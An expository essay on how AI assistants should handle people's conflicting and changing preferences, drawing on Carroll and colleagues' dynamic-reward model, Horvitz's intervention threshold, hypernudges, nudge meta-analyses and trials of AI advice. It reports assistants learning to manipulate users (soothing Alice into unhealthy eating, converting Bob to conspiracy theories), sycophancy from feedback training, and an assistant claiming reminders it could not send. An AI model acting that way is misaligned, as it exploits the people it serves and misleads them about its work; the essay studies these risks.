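Some choices shouldn't count as evidence, because the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, when traffic is coming from the right. The visitors don't want to be hit, and would wait if they noticed the traffic. Similarly, if Mara thinks her essay is due next Friday but it is due tomorrow, her request for a fourth episode is poor evidence of what she wants. The assistant can tell her the date and let her choose again. If she still wants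 the episode, the assistant can no longer discount her choice as a misunderstanding.

Infante and colleagues consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach similar to purification, since it also discards choices that people make when their reasoning is impaired. The comparison is fair, but Bernheim and Rangel assume much less. They don't expect the remaining choices to rank every option, and they accept the ambiguity that is left. An assistant that took this approach would have to admit that it often doesn't know which of two options is better for the person.

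Bernheim and Rangel explain why asking Mara whether her goal or her Thursday-night choice should count can't settle the matter. She has to answer before Thursday night, when she is away from the temptation, just as she was when she wrote the goal. Some people would trust her answer because distance protects her from lapses of self-control. Others think that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it in advance. We can't decide between these views from choices alone, and asking her to choose between them would raise the same problem.

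If people can tell an assistant to hold them to their goals, most will switch that setting on while they are planning, so their decision to use it isn't independent evidence that their plans deserve priority over their later choices. They may still be entitled to bind their later selves, but that depends on ethics as well as evidence about what they want.

### When preferences change

So far, Mara has switched between two sets of preferences that stay the same. Over several years, though, what people want changes, partly because of the advice they get.

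*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both her earlier and her current preferences.

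Suppose a company trained its assistant to maximise the future satisfaction of a user, Alice. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. Her earlier self would have been horrified, and might have called this manipulation.

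To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of how an agent's actions affect the world and earn rewards. The usual version has one fixed reward function, which scores every outcome. Their version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), lets the scoring change along with the person. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
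- Θ (theta) is the set of *cognitive states* that the person could reach. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects the person's judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions available to the assistant.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give this action and its result when in cognitive state θ.

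A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens in another. For example, Alice has an opinion today about what the assistant should do if she later stops caring about her health. Sometimes the person would judge the same assistant behaviour best in every cognitive state they could reach, and the assistant can follow it. Otherwise, someone has to choose which state's judgments count.

Carroll and colleagues also use the DR-MDP to define influence as the difference between how a person changes and how they would have changed if the assistant had done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Training can select this behaviour just because it scores higher, without the assistant intending anything.

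### Three ways to get Bob wrong

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores each showing at −100 and each step without one at 10. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at 100 and each step without one at −100. If the assistant stops, he goes back to his original state.

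If Bob scores each step as he experiences it, two steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone totals 30. Converting him therefore gives the higher total over three or more steps.

The result depends on which Bob does the scoring. The table gives the three-step totals when he starts out unconverted:

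| Preferences used for scoring | Show theories at every step | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |

Scoring by final preferences makes the problem worse, because the total no longer counts Bob's original objection. Converting him raises the total even over a single step, since he rates the showing 100 afterwards.

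Scoring by initial preferences seems to give the right answer, but only because Bob started out unconverted. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learned what he wanted, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him theories. The assistant would even convert him again if he lost interest by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because if he still believed the theories, he would ask for more of them.

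An assistant that relies on people's initial preferences can also push them into lives they come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but it won't make him happy, and he will be averse to it if he becomes one. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he then scores each step at −10.

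The converted Bob's real enjoyment of the theories is a possible defence of momentary scoring. But adding his scores to the original Bob's assumes that a point means the same to both, and it isn't clear how anyone would check. Also, if the original Bob knew how the assistant would add the scores, he could protect himself by reporting −1,000 instead of −100. The converted Bob could respond by reporting 1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

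### Diana's personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. After exercising, she feels energised and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and would object.

Many people will feel that converting Bob to conspiracy theories is wrong and that nudging Diana off the couch is fine, or at least much less bad. But a rule that uses only the scores and probabilities can't treat the two cases differently, because these are identical, so if it forbids converting Bob, it also forbids nudging Diana.

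The difference must come from something the model leaves out. Diana probably knows how exercise affects her mood and could explain why she is glad of the nudge, whereas Bob's later approval depends on beliefs he acquired from the material he now approves of. An assistant that stored only satisfaction ratings would lose this information. It would need to record how a preference came about as well as how strong it is.

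### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give an assistant. The table shows what the best policy under each would do to Bob, who starts out unconverted, and to Derek, who starts out wanting to be a poet:

| Objective | What it maximises | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores from the person at each moment | Yes | No | Early objections can lose to later approval |
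| Final reward | Scores from the person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Scores from the person at the start | No | Yes | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores from the person as they would have become without the assistant | No | Yes | Can't aim for improvements in their preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Momentary scores, without changing how the person's preferences develop | No | No | Often allows almost nothing |
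| Myopic reward | The current person's score for the next step only | No | Yes | Ignores later consequences |
| Privileged reward | Scores from one chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Benefits that no reachable version would reject | No | No | Often allows only inaction |

An assistant that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change someone now and benefit later, which rules out some slow forms of influence. But it will keep choosing clickbait, which gets an immediate click even though it makes readers trust the service less. A system that looks further ahead can take the lost trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also gives the system time to benefit from converting Bob, so developers can't prevent manipulation just by adjusting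 how far ahead it looks.

Natural shifts reward is more promising, since it lets people develop without locking in their first preferences. It fails with Derek because he would have kept his ambition even without the assistant, so the assistant is still scored against that ambition. Developers would also need to estimate what someone would have wanted without the assistant, which would be mostly guesswork for someone who has used one every day for five years.

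ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, first rejects any policy that some reachable version of the person would consider worse than inaction. This is the "unambiguous desirability" in the name. From the remaining policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Mara's assistant could therefore find her the same takeaway for less money, since no version of her is likely to mind, but it couldn't push her to go to bed at eleven if the Mara of that moment would rather be left alone.

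ParetoUD is close to Bernheim and Rangel's method, which also relies on agreement and supports no conclusion without it. They prove that, in some settings, their method is equivalent to requiring agreement between a person's different selves. ParetoUD can be stricter because it requires agreement from every version of the person that the assistant could bring about. The converted Bob can block an improvement even if he will never exist unless the assistant creates him. That seems to give him too much say, but excluding him would require judging which versions of Bob are legitimate, which ParetoUD was supposed to avoid.

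Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be much use. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the clear failures in the paper's main examples mostly by doing nothing. They would also leave Diana on the couch, which is a real drawback if she later wishes that somebody had helped her up. Privileged reward can handle both Bob and Diana, but only if someone chooses the right version of each. The mathematics doesn't settle that choice, so the developer would have to make the difficult judgment.

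These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the assistant already knows every version of the person and how one turns into another, which makes its task easier than it would be in practice. Even then, the assistant has no neutral way to choose between the versions. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help their friends acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

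Comparing an assistant's action with doing nothing is especially difficult when the assistant already plays a part in someone's life. If Mara has relied on a bedtime reminder for six months, stopping it will affect her too. "Inaction" could mean sending no reminder tonight, continuing as before, or never having sold her the assistant. The same reminder could count as influence when compared with one of these baselines but not another.

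### From Bob to real training methods

Developers of chat assistants don't usually describe their goals in these terms, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble some of the eight objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time are closest to real-time reward, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. This gives another explanation for sycophancy. These comparisons are approximate and depend on simplifying assumptions about the training.

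A developer could also learn a person's preferences once and then train an assistant to satisfy them over long conversations, which would resemble initial reward. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would then probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have begun to question them.

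In later experiments, language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate some of those users, which made the concern less theoretical. Work from 2026 offers more detailed ideas for training assistants on longer-term outcomes, but these still require choosing whose preferences count.

For example, Anderson and colleagues propose preferring conversations that end in less regret. This is close to scoring them by the user's final preferences, so it could reward an assistant for talking Mara out of wanting her degree. Developers could partly guard against this by also recording what she wanted before the conversation and why she changed her mind.

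Laukkonen and colleagues want an assistant's memory to separate long-term projects from impulses, an approach closer to privileged reward. This would work well for someone who has clearly said which is which. If the assistant does the sorting, it can easily repeat behaviour latticing's mistake with the man who cooked with friends. If it classed those evenings as impulses, it would count replacing them with research as progress.

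### A weak moment or a change of mind?

Alice's request for fast food is hard to judge because it has several possible explanations, and they don't all involve a change in what she wants:

1. She is hungry. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a passing state like this should count as a real change in someone's preferences. It is also probably the situation she had in mind when she asked the assistant to refuse, so her earlier instruction has a strong claim.
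2. She has learned something. Perhaps a doctor has told her that an occasional burger is fine. She still wants to be healthy, and refusing the order would no longer help her.
3. She has changed her mind. She may now care more about enjoying her food than about the risks. It is her life, and she is the one who has to live with the refusals, so her new view has a strong claim too.
4. The assistant has changed her mind. If it has spent months soothing her worries, her request is weaker evidence of what she wants, because the assistant helped to produce it.

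An assistant can't tell from one order which of these explanations is right, but it could ask Alice what has changed, and ask again after lunch on another day. If hunger explains the order, her answer should vary with the time of day, whereas a real change of mind should last. To check whether it had influenced her, the assistant would need a record of what it had told her about food and health. Ideally, someone else would review this record, because an assistant that had misled her might also misjudge its own advice.

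In her original instruction, Alice also expressed a preference about which of her future preferences the assistant should follow, which a simple list of likes and dislikes would miss. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences. Alice could then say that she would welcome a change of mind after talking to her doctor, but not one that came from months of reassurance.

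Mara could do something similar with her sleep goal. Suppose she has asked for a fourth episode every Thursday since September, and has said on several Sunday mornings, when she was rested, that she doesn't mind being tired on Fridays. Her assistant would then have a good reason to ask whether the goal should be "sleep more, except on Thursdays". That reason would be much weaker if the assistant had told her on those Sundays that one short night does no harm.

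## When and how an assistant intervenes in a choice

Mara's assistant may have a good reason to ask about her sleep goal but ask at a bad time, such as eleven at night in the middle of an episode. Even a sensible question disrupts what she is doing. In the 1990s a Microsoft researcher worked out a rule for weighing this disruption in a much simpler assistant, and developers still build on it.

### A threshold for stepping in

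Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz set the cut-off by expected utility, the average value of an action once each outcome is weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the person wants the help. B is the benefit of a hit, meaning how much better off they are if the assistant steps in when they want it to than if it does nothing. C is the cost of a false alarm, when it steps in and they would rather it hadn't. Compared with doing nothing, stepping in is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is above zero when:

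p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the assistant is considering switching off autoplay after Mara's second episode. This is worth 2 to her if she wants it and −3 if she doesn't, because it interferes with her conversation with her sister. The threshold for the probability that she wants it is 3/(2 + 3), or 0.6, so an assistant that puts this probability at 0.5 should leave autoplay on.

Whoever chooses those two values decides how intrusive the assistant is:

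| Who sets the values | Cost of a false alarm | Benefit of a hit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, on an ordinary evening | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| A user who hates interruptions | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| A company that wants people to use the assistant more | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

With p at 0.5, only the company's assistant steps in, and it will be wrong about half the time. Mara couldn't learn why it steps in by inspecting everything it believes about her, because the other assistants have the same beliefs. LookOut let people enter the values or set the thresholds directly.

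Recent designs keep the trade-off between helping and intruding but often express it as a single weight, λ. *PASK* (2026) scores a proactive agent on the help it gives minus λ times the disruption it causes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also caps the number of questions per session, and defines λ as how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. In principle, this definition ties the weight to the user's own priorities, but someone still has to choose its value.

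Horvitz considered a third option, asking first. Suppose that asking Mara about autoplay is worth 1.5 if she wants it off and -0.5 if she doesn't. The assistant should then stay silent when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.83, and act on its own only when it is above 0.83. With the option to ask, the assistant interrupts Mara more often but acts on its own less often.

The values also change with the situation. A false alarm is worse when someone is absorbed in another task, and a missed chance to help is worse when they are in a hurry. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read long emails before any offer of help, so LookOut waited longer for those. If the user ignored its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

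The rule works best when "wants the help" has a clear meaning. LookOut could check its guess by noting whether the user opened the calendar. With autoplay, the probability p might be 0.9 if it refers to what Mara would say on Sunday and 0.2 if it refers to what she would say during the episode. The formula accepts either value, so a developer who fills in p chooses between her two preferences, perhaps without realising it.

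### Gumbo

Shaikh and colleagues applied Horvitz's rule in Gumbo, a proactive assistant that runs on their General User Model (GUM). Whenever the GUM forms a new proposition about the user, for example that they are probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago, Gumbo retrieves related propositions, such as that they have no formal clothes and a small budget. A language model then writes five suggestions, which might include looking for cheap suit rentals in Chicago.

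The language model then estimates the probability that the user would find the suggestion valuable. It also rates three things from 1 to 10: the benefit of helping, the harm of an unwanted interruption, and the harm of failing to help when the user needs it. Gumbo shows the suggestion if the probability exceeds the rating for interruption harm divided by the sum of all three ratings. In Mara's case, adding a rating of 1 for the harm of failing to help would lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5.

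This means nobody has to enter costs by hand for every possible suggestion, but it also makes the assistant more likely to speak. The benefit of finding a suit and the cost of not finding one are largely the same thing, so a model that rates both highly counts it twice. The scale also limits how sure the assistant must be before it speaks. It never needs a probability above 0.83, even for a suggestion with the highest possible interruption cost and the lowest possible value.

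In practice, too many suggestions got through. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to the rule's assumption that interruptions are independent, even though the tenth in an hour is more annoying than the first. They added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which would still allow 480 in an eight-hour day.

Gumbo tries to carry out a suggestion before showing it if this has no irreversible side effects. For example, it can search for suit rentals but shouldn't order a suit. If the user gives a suggestion a thumbs down, that goes into the GUM as another observation.

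In the five-day study, Gumbo spent the first day only observing its five users' screens, then made suggestions on the other four. Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and everyone was excited about at least one. One person got a moving plan that worked backwards from the move-in date and took account of the budget and the roommate, even though half the messages between the person and the roommate weren't in English. Another finally learned how to switch on Gmail notifications. Two of the five wanted to keep the system after the study.

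About 21% of Gumbo's suggestions were on the right track but badly executed. It told one man that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game he wanted to watch discreetly at work, but it had no way to send them. It also suggested things people had already done or were about to finish. When it looked into a podcast for one participant, the outline was decent, but the participant called the connections it drew to their work "total garbage". The participant was still glad of the suggestion because it prompted them to finally listen to the podcast and then work for hours.

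All five participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so they were probably more forgiving than paying customers would be. The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know whether the assistant helped them get more done. It does show that a language model can find suggestions people wouldn't have thought to request, though finding the right moment to offer them seems harder.

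*Oops, Not Now* (2026), a small study of a game, supports this. Ten people played with an AI helper called PEARL, and four disliked its unprompted interruptions. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it. One complained that PEARL gave feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates."

People may be more open to an assistant's suggestions when they are stuck on a dull decision. In *ProAgent* (2025), a trial of a proactive assistant with 20 people, several appreciated suggestions about where or what to eat because they often struggled to decide. Similarly, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites research finding that whether people welcome a phone notification depends on what they are doing, what it says, who sent it and how they have responded to earlier ones.

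### Ways to steer Mara's Thursday

Speaking up is only one way to influence a choice. The table lists eight, with an example of how each could push Mara towards bed or towards another episode:

| Means | Towards bed | Towards another episode |
|---|---|---|
| What it mentions first | Tomorrow's early start | The new episode |
| What it leaves out | That the next episode is out | That she starts early tomorrow |
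| Defaults | Autoplay is off unless she turns it on | Autoplay is on unless she turns it off |
| Framing | "That would make three hours of television" | "It's only 45 minutes" |
| Timing | Speaks as the credits roll | Waits until the next episode has begun |
| Reminders | Repeats her sleep goal at half past ten | Says that her sister has started watching |
| Friction | Asks her to confirm each episode | Starts an episode with one tap |
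| Acting without asking | Closes the app at eleven | Queues the whole series |

Some of these interventions are much harder for her to notice than others. She can see a reminder and disagree with it. If she asks for restaurants and gets three, she can see their order but not a fourth that the assistant dropped. An assistant can also steer her by staying silent, and a log of its messages would not show that.

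The interventions in the second and last rows can go beyond nudging, which by definition leaves every option open. A restaurant that the assistant never mentions is technically still available, but if Mara orders everything through the assistant, the effect is much the same as if it didn't exist. Closing the app is closer to a nudge if she can reopen it with one tap than if she has to enter a password.

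Ding and colleagues suggest that an assistant take over routine tasks that are low in risk and easy to reverse, but explain itself, ask for consent or bring in another person when the matter is health, learning or emotional support. This rule is sensible for most errands but hard to apply to Mara's evening, because the assistant decides one night at a time, and a single late night is trivial and reversible even though a year of them is a health problem.

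### Hypernudges and boosts

A cafeteria director has to choose one layout for everybody, but software can continually adjust a nudge to each person. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word *hypernudge* for this. The software changes the choices a person sees, records the reaction and changes them again, using data on how that person and many others have responded.

Mara's assistant might ask "Do you still want an early night?" on the first Thursday, and she might ignore it. The next week it mentions her early start, which also fails. In the third week it says that her sister is going to bed, and Mara closes the laptop. By November it mentions her sister at about 10:40 p.m. on nights when Mara has had a long day. None of these messages is sinister by itself, and the sister may really be going to bed. But the assistant has found the approach that works on Mara, and it could use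 the same approach to sell her something.

A *boost* builds a person's own skill at making decisions. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted boosts with nudges, also in 2017. The assistant could help Mara form a simple plan, such as "when the credits of the second episode roll, I put the laptop in the kitchen", or show her how to work out what takeaways cost her in a month. If the boost works, she keeps the skill after she cancels her subscription to the assistant. A company therefore has a reason to prefer hypernudges, which stop working when she cancels.

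Boosts require effort, though, and Mara may not want a lesson on a Thursday night. A good default is probably kinder for a decision she makes once, like picking a broadband plan, while a boost makes more sense for one she will face every week for years.

Hypernudges may not need secrecy. A 2026 review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, cites evidence that a nudge works about as well when people know about it, but that its effect depends on whether they already wanted the option. If this holds for assistants, Mara's assistant could tell her exactly why it mentions her sister and keep most of its influence. The evidence also suggests that an assistant could fairly easily steer her towards something she half wants, whether that is going to bed or watching the fourth episode.

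### How well nudges work

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled over 440 results from more than 200 studies. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If people's usual sleep had a standard deviation of an hour, an effect of 0.43 would mean about 26 more minutes a night, which would be a very good result for a change as small as moving a button or rewording a message.

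Defaults had the largest average effect size, 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also expected about 15% of nudges to backfire. They acknowledged that researchers are more likely to publish successes, and calculated that a moderate bias of this kind would reduce the overall average to 0.31.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They reanalysed the same data with a method that averages several statistical models of how results go missing:

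| Kind of nudge or subject | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels or comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults or the order of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders or commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
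| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On these figures, Mara's 26 minutes shrink to about two and a half. The reanalysis's title is accurate but easy to misread. For nudges overall, the data were almost equally compatible with no average effect and some average effect. For information and assistance, they clearly favoured no effect. For structure, the effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43, so defaults may still work well. Reminders, probably the most common thing an assistant does, belong to a category with some of the weakest support.

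Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also reanalysed the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected average as −0.01, but argues that both critiques mislead by reporting only an average. The critiques' models also imply that real effects vary widely between nudges, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. Among nudges that work in the intended direction, the estimated average effect is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

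Nudge effects do vary widely, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. But the averages for successful nudges are less impressive than they look, because even if effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would average 0.4. Nobody planning a nudge knows in advance which half it will land in. A government sending one letter to a million people has to guess or run a trial first, whereas a personal assistant can try something on Mara every week and keep what works. Hypernudges can therefore benefit from the wide variation around a poor average that makes ordinary nudges unreliable.

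Counting every trial, published or not, gives a less biased estimate of how well nudges work. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small studies made worse. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, notes that the average government trial had about 10,000 participants and the average academic trial had 484.

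The 8.7 figure may not mean much in any case. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, argues that such averages combine results that aren't comparable. The 1.4-point figure also averages across different subjects and methods, but at least it leaves out no failures.

The largest synthesis, *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials of nudges, boosts and incentives. The average effect was 0.173 before correcting for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards. The corrected effect is small but probably not zero. Because it pools all three approaches, it doesn't show whether boosts work better than nudges.

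These results also affect the threshold. Horvitz's rule assumes that intervening delivers the benefit, which is true of filling in a calendar entry, but a bedtime reminder helps only if Mara goes to bed. Suppose a reminder is worth 2 when it works, but works on only one in ten of the nights when she wants it. The expected benefit of a wanted reminder falls to 0.2, and with a false alarm still counting as a loss of 3, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.94. An assistant that accounted for this would send far fewer reminders, or find ways to make each one much easier to ignore.

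Some interventions work far better than average. Mertens and colleagues cite Save More Tomorrow, in which employees commit in advance to putting part of their future pay rises into a pension. Their saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6%. Those employees chose to join, so some would have saved more anyway, but unlike a reminder, the plan needs only one decision, and people who then forget about it keep saving. Similarly, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis on healthy eating in which making good food easier to reach had a larger effect than labels or attractive pictures. Mara's assistant might therefore do more for her savings by setting up a payday transfer, with her agreement, than by commenting on every takeaway.

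### Well-timed prompts and AI coaches

Most of those trials tested a single message or layout. Health researchers have also studied *just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which use current data about a person to decide whether and when to send a prompt, and what it should say. This is close to what a proactive assistant does.

In a 2019 trial of an app called HeartSteps, the behavioural scientist Predrag Klasnja and colleagues followed 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion suited to the weather, the time and the person's location, so the researchers could compare each person's steps with and without a suggestion. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253 over the next half hour, a 14% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. At the start of the study, a suggestion added 167 steps, but the effect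 faded over the six weeks. Suggestions to walk worked better than suggestions to stand up and move, which had no detectable effect.

Even five suggestions a day would add only about 175 steps, or a couple of minutes' walking, and some of those steps may replace walking the person would have done later. The fading of the effect is more worrying for a product that people keep for years, and a one-week study would have made HeartSteps look very effective.

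One much longer trial tested an AI coach over 12 months. In *JAMA* in 2025, Nestoras Mathioudakis and colleagues reported assigning 368 adults with prediabetes either to a programme with human coaches or to an app that used machine learning to personalise its prompts about weight, food and exercise. By the end, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a combined target for weight, activity and blood sugar. This is good evidence that automated prompts can match an ordinary human-led programme in people with a clear medical reason to change. However, the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many would have reached the target without either programme.

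Conversation may add less than one might expect. In a four-week study of 54 people in 2025, Matthew Jörke and colleagues at Stanford compared Bloom, an exercise app with a language model as its coach, with a version without the language model. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them. People with the AI coach did report enjoying exercise more and believing in it more strongly. With about 27 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is many times the corrected average effect for behaviour change, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Four weeks is also too short to learn whether greater enjoyment leads to more exercise.

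Both apps served people who had signed up to change one thing. Mara hasn't enrolled in a sleep programme, and her assistant also has to consider her degree, her money and her sister.

### Doing more and doing less

An assistant's advice also depends on which options it generates. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes eight studies of the advice people give to strangers, friends and themselves. Some scenarios involved a harmful habit, such as gambling, and others the lack of a good one, such as exercise. In every setting, people suggested adding an activity far more often than stopping one. They thought doing more would be easier and more beneficial. Advice on Reddit and from ChatGPT followed the same pattern.

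Suggesting that someone add an activity is sometimes better than suggesting they cut back, because "go for a run" is easier to act on than "worry less". But each addition takes time and energy from something else. An assistant trying to help Mara sleep could suggest a meditation app, a sleep diary and cooking in advance on Sundays. These are all reasonable ideas, but they would fill the evenings she is trying to free.

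The design of proactive assistants may strengthen this tendency. Gumbo looks for suggestions it can carry out, and it can draft a meal plan much more easily than it can help someone give up a commitment. Nadia Adelina, a researcher on the advice studies, recommends building in prompts that explore what people might remove from their lives. Mara's assistant could ask whether she wants to take one fewer module next term, or whether she still wants its reminder at half past ten.

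## What AI advice does to behaviour and wellbeing

A general assistant, unlike HeartSteps or the prediabetes app, advises people on whatever is bothering them, from a sore knee to a failing marriage. Since 2025, several large experiments have measured whether people act on this advice and how they feel afterwards.

### Do people follow it?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the most direct test in July 2025. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 UK adults a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used chat models. Each person first chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then assigned people at random to nine groups. A control group talked about a hobby or interest. The other eight groups discussed the subject they had chosen,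 with every combination of three settings:

- Safety: the model's instructions either emphasised safe practice or barely mentioned it.
- Actionability: the instructions asked for either specific steps or general advice.
- Personal information: the model either received the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers, or knew only what came up in conversation.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because GPT-4o offers suggestions even in a chat about board games. People followed advice about health most often (73.0%) and advice about careers least often (64.8%), perhaps because three weeks is enough time to book a doctor's appointment but not to change jobs.

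GPT-4o must have changed the behaviour of fewer than 76% of participants. Someone who already meant to see a doctor, and heard the same from the model, would count as having followed its advice. The trial had no group that wrote down its plans without an AI, so it can't show how common this was. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have answered "yes" after trying the easiest of several suggestions. The 16-point gap between the advice groups and the control group doesn't measure persuasion either, because people usually have more reason to act on advice about a sore knee than about a board game.

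Even if the true figure is much lower than the reported one, this is a lot of influence for 20 minutes of conversation. It also didn't fall much when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was, and people still followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice. The researchers worry that people don't adjust their trust to the possible consequences. That may be true, but someone with alarming symptoms also has a better reason than most to follow advice to see a doctor.

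Access to personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Of the three settings, only this one had a reliable effect, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant with months of memories could have a larger effect.

The trial was safer than ordinary use because another model checked every reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

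### Does following it help?

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. They describe the early gap as advice lowering wellbeing in one place and as hobby chats raising it in another. Most likely, talking about a hobby cheers people up for an hour or so in a way that talking about a bad job doesn't.

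By the follow-up, people who followed the advice had gained 0.11 more wellbeing than people who didn't. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the same comparison in the hobby group showed a larger difference of 0.17, and trying a new board game probably isn't better for people than sorting out their health. More likely, people who are ready to make changes tend both to follow suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestion.

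At the follow-up, people who got advice from a model with their personal information scored 0.05 higher than people whose model didn't have it. But they scored almost exactly the same as the hobby group, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.06 to 0.06. The result suggests that if Mara discusses a problem with a chatbot, she will do slightly better with one that has her personal information. It gives her no reason to expect that discussing the problem will leave her happier in three weeks than chatting about gardening.

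An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted how many moved into the clinical range for symptoms of depression or anxiety. Roughly 6–8% of each group did, with no sign of a difference between advice and hobbies.

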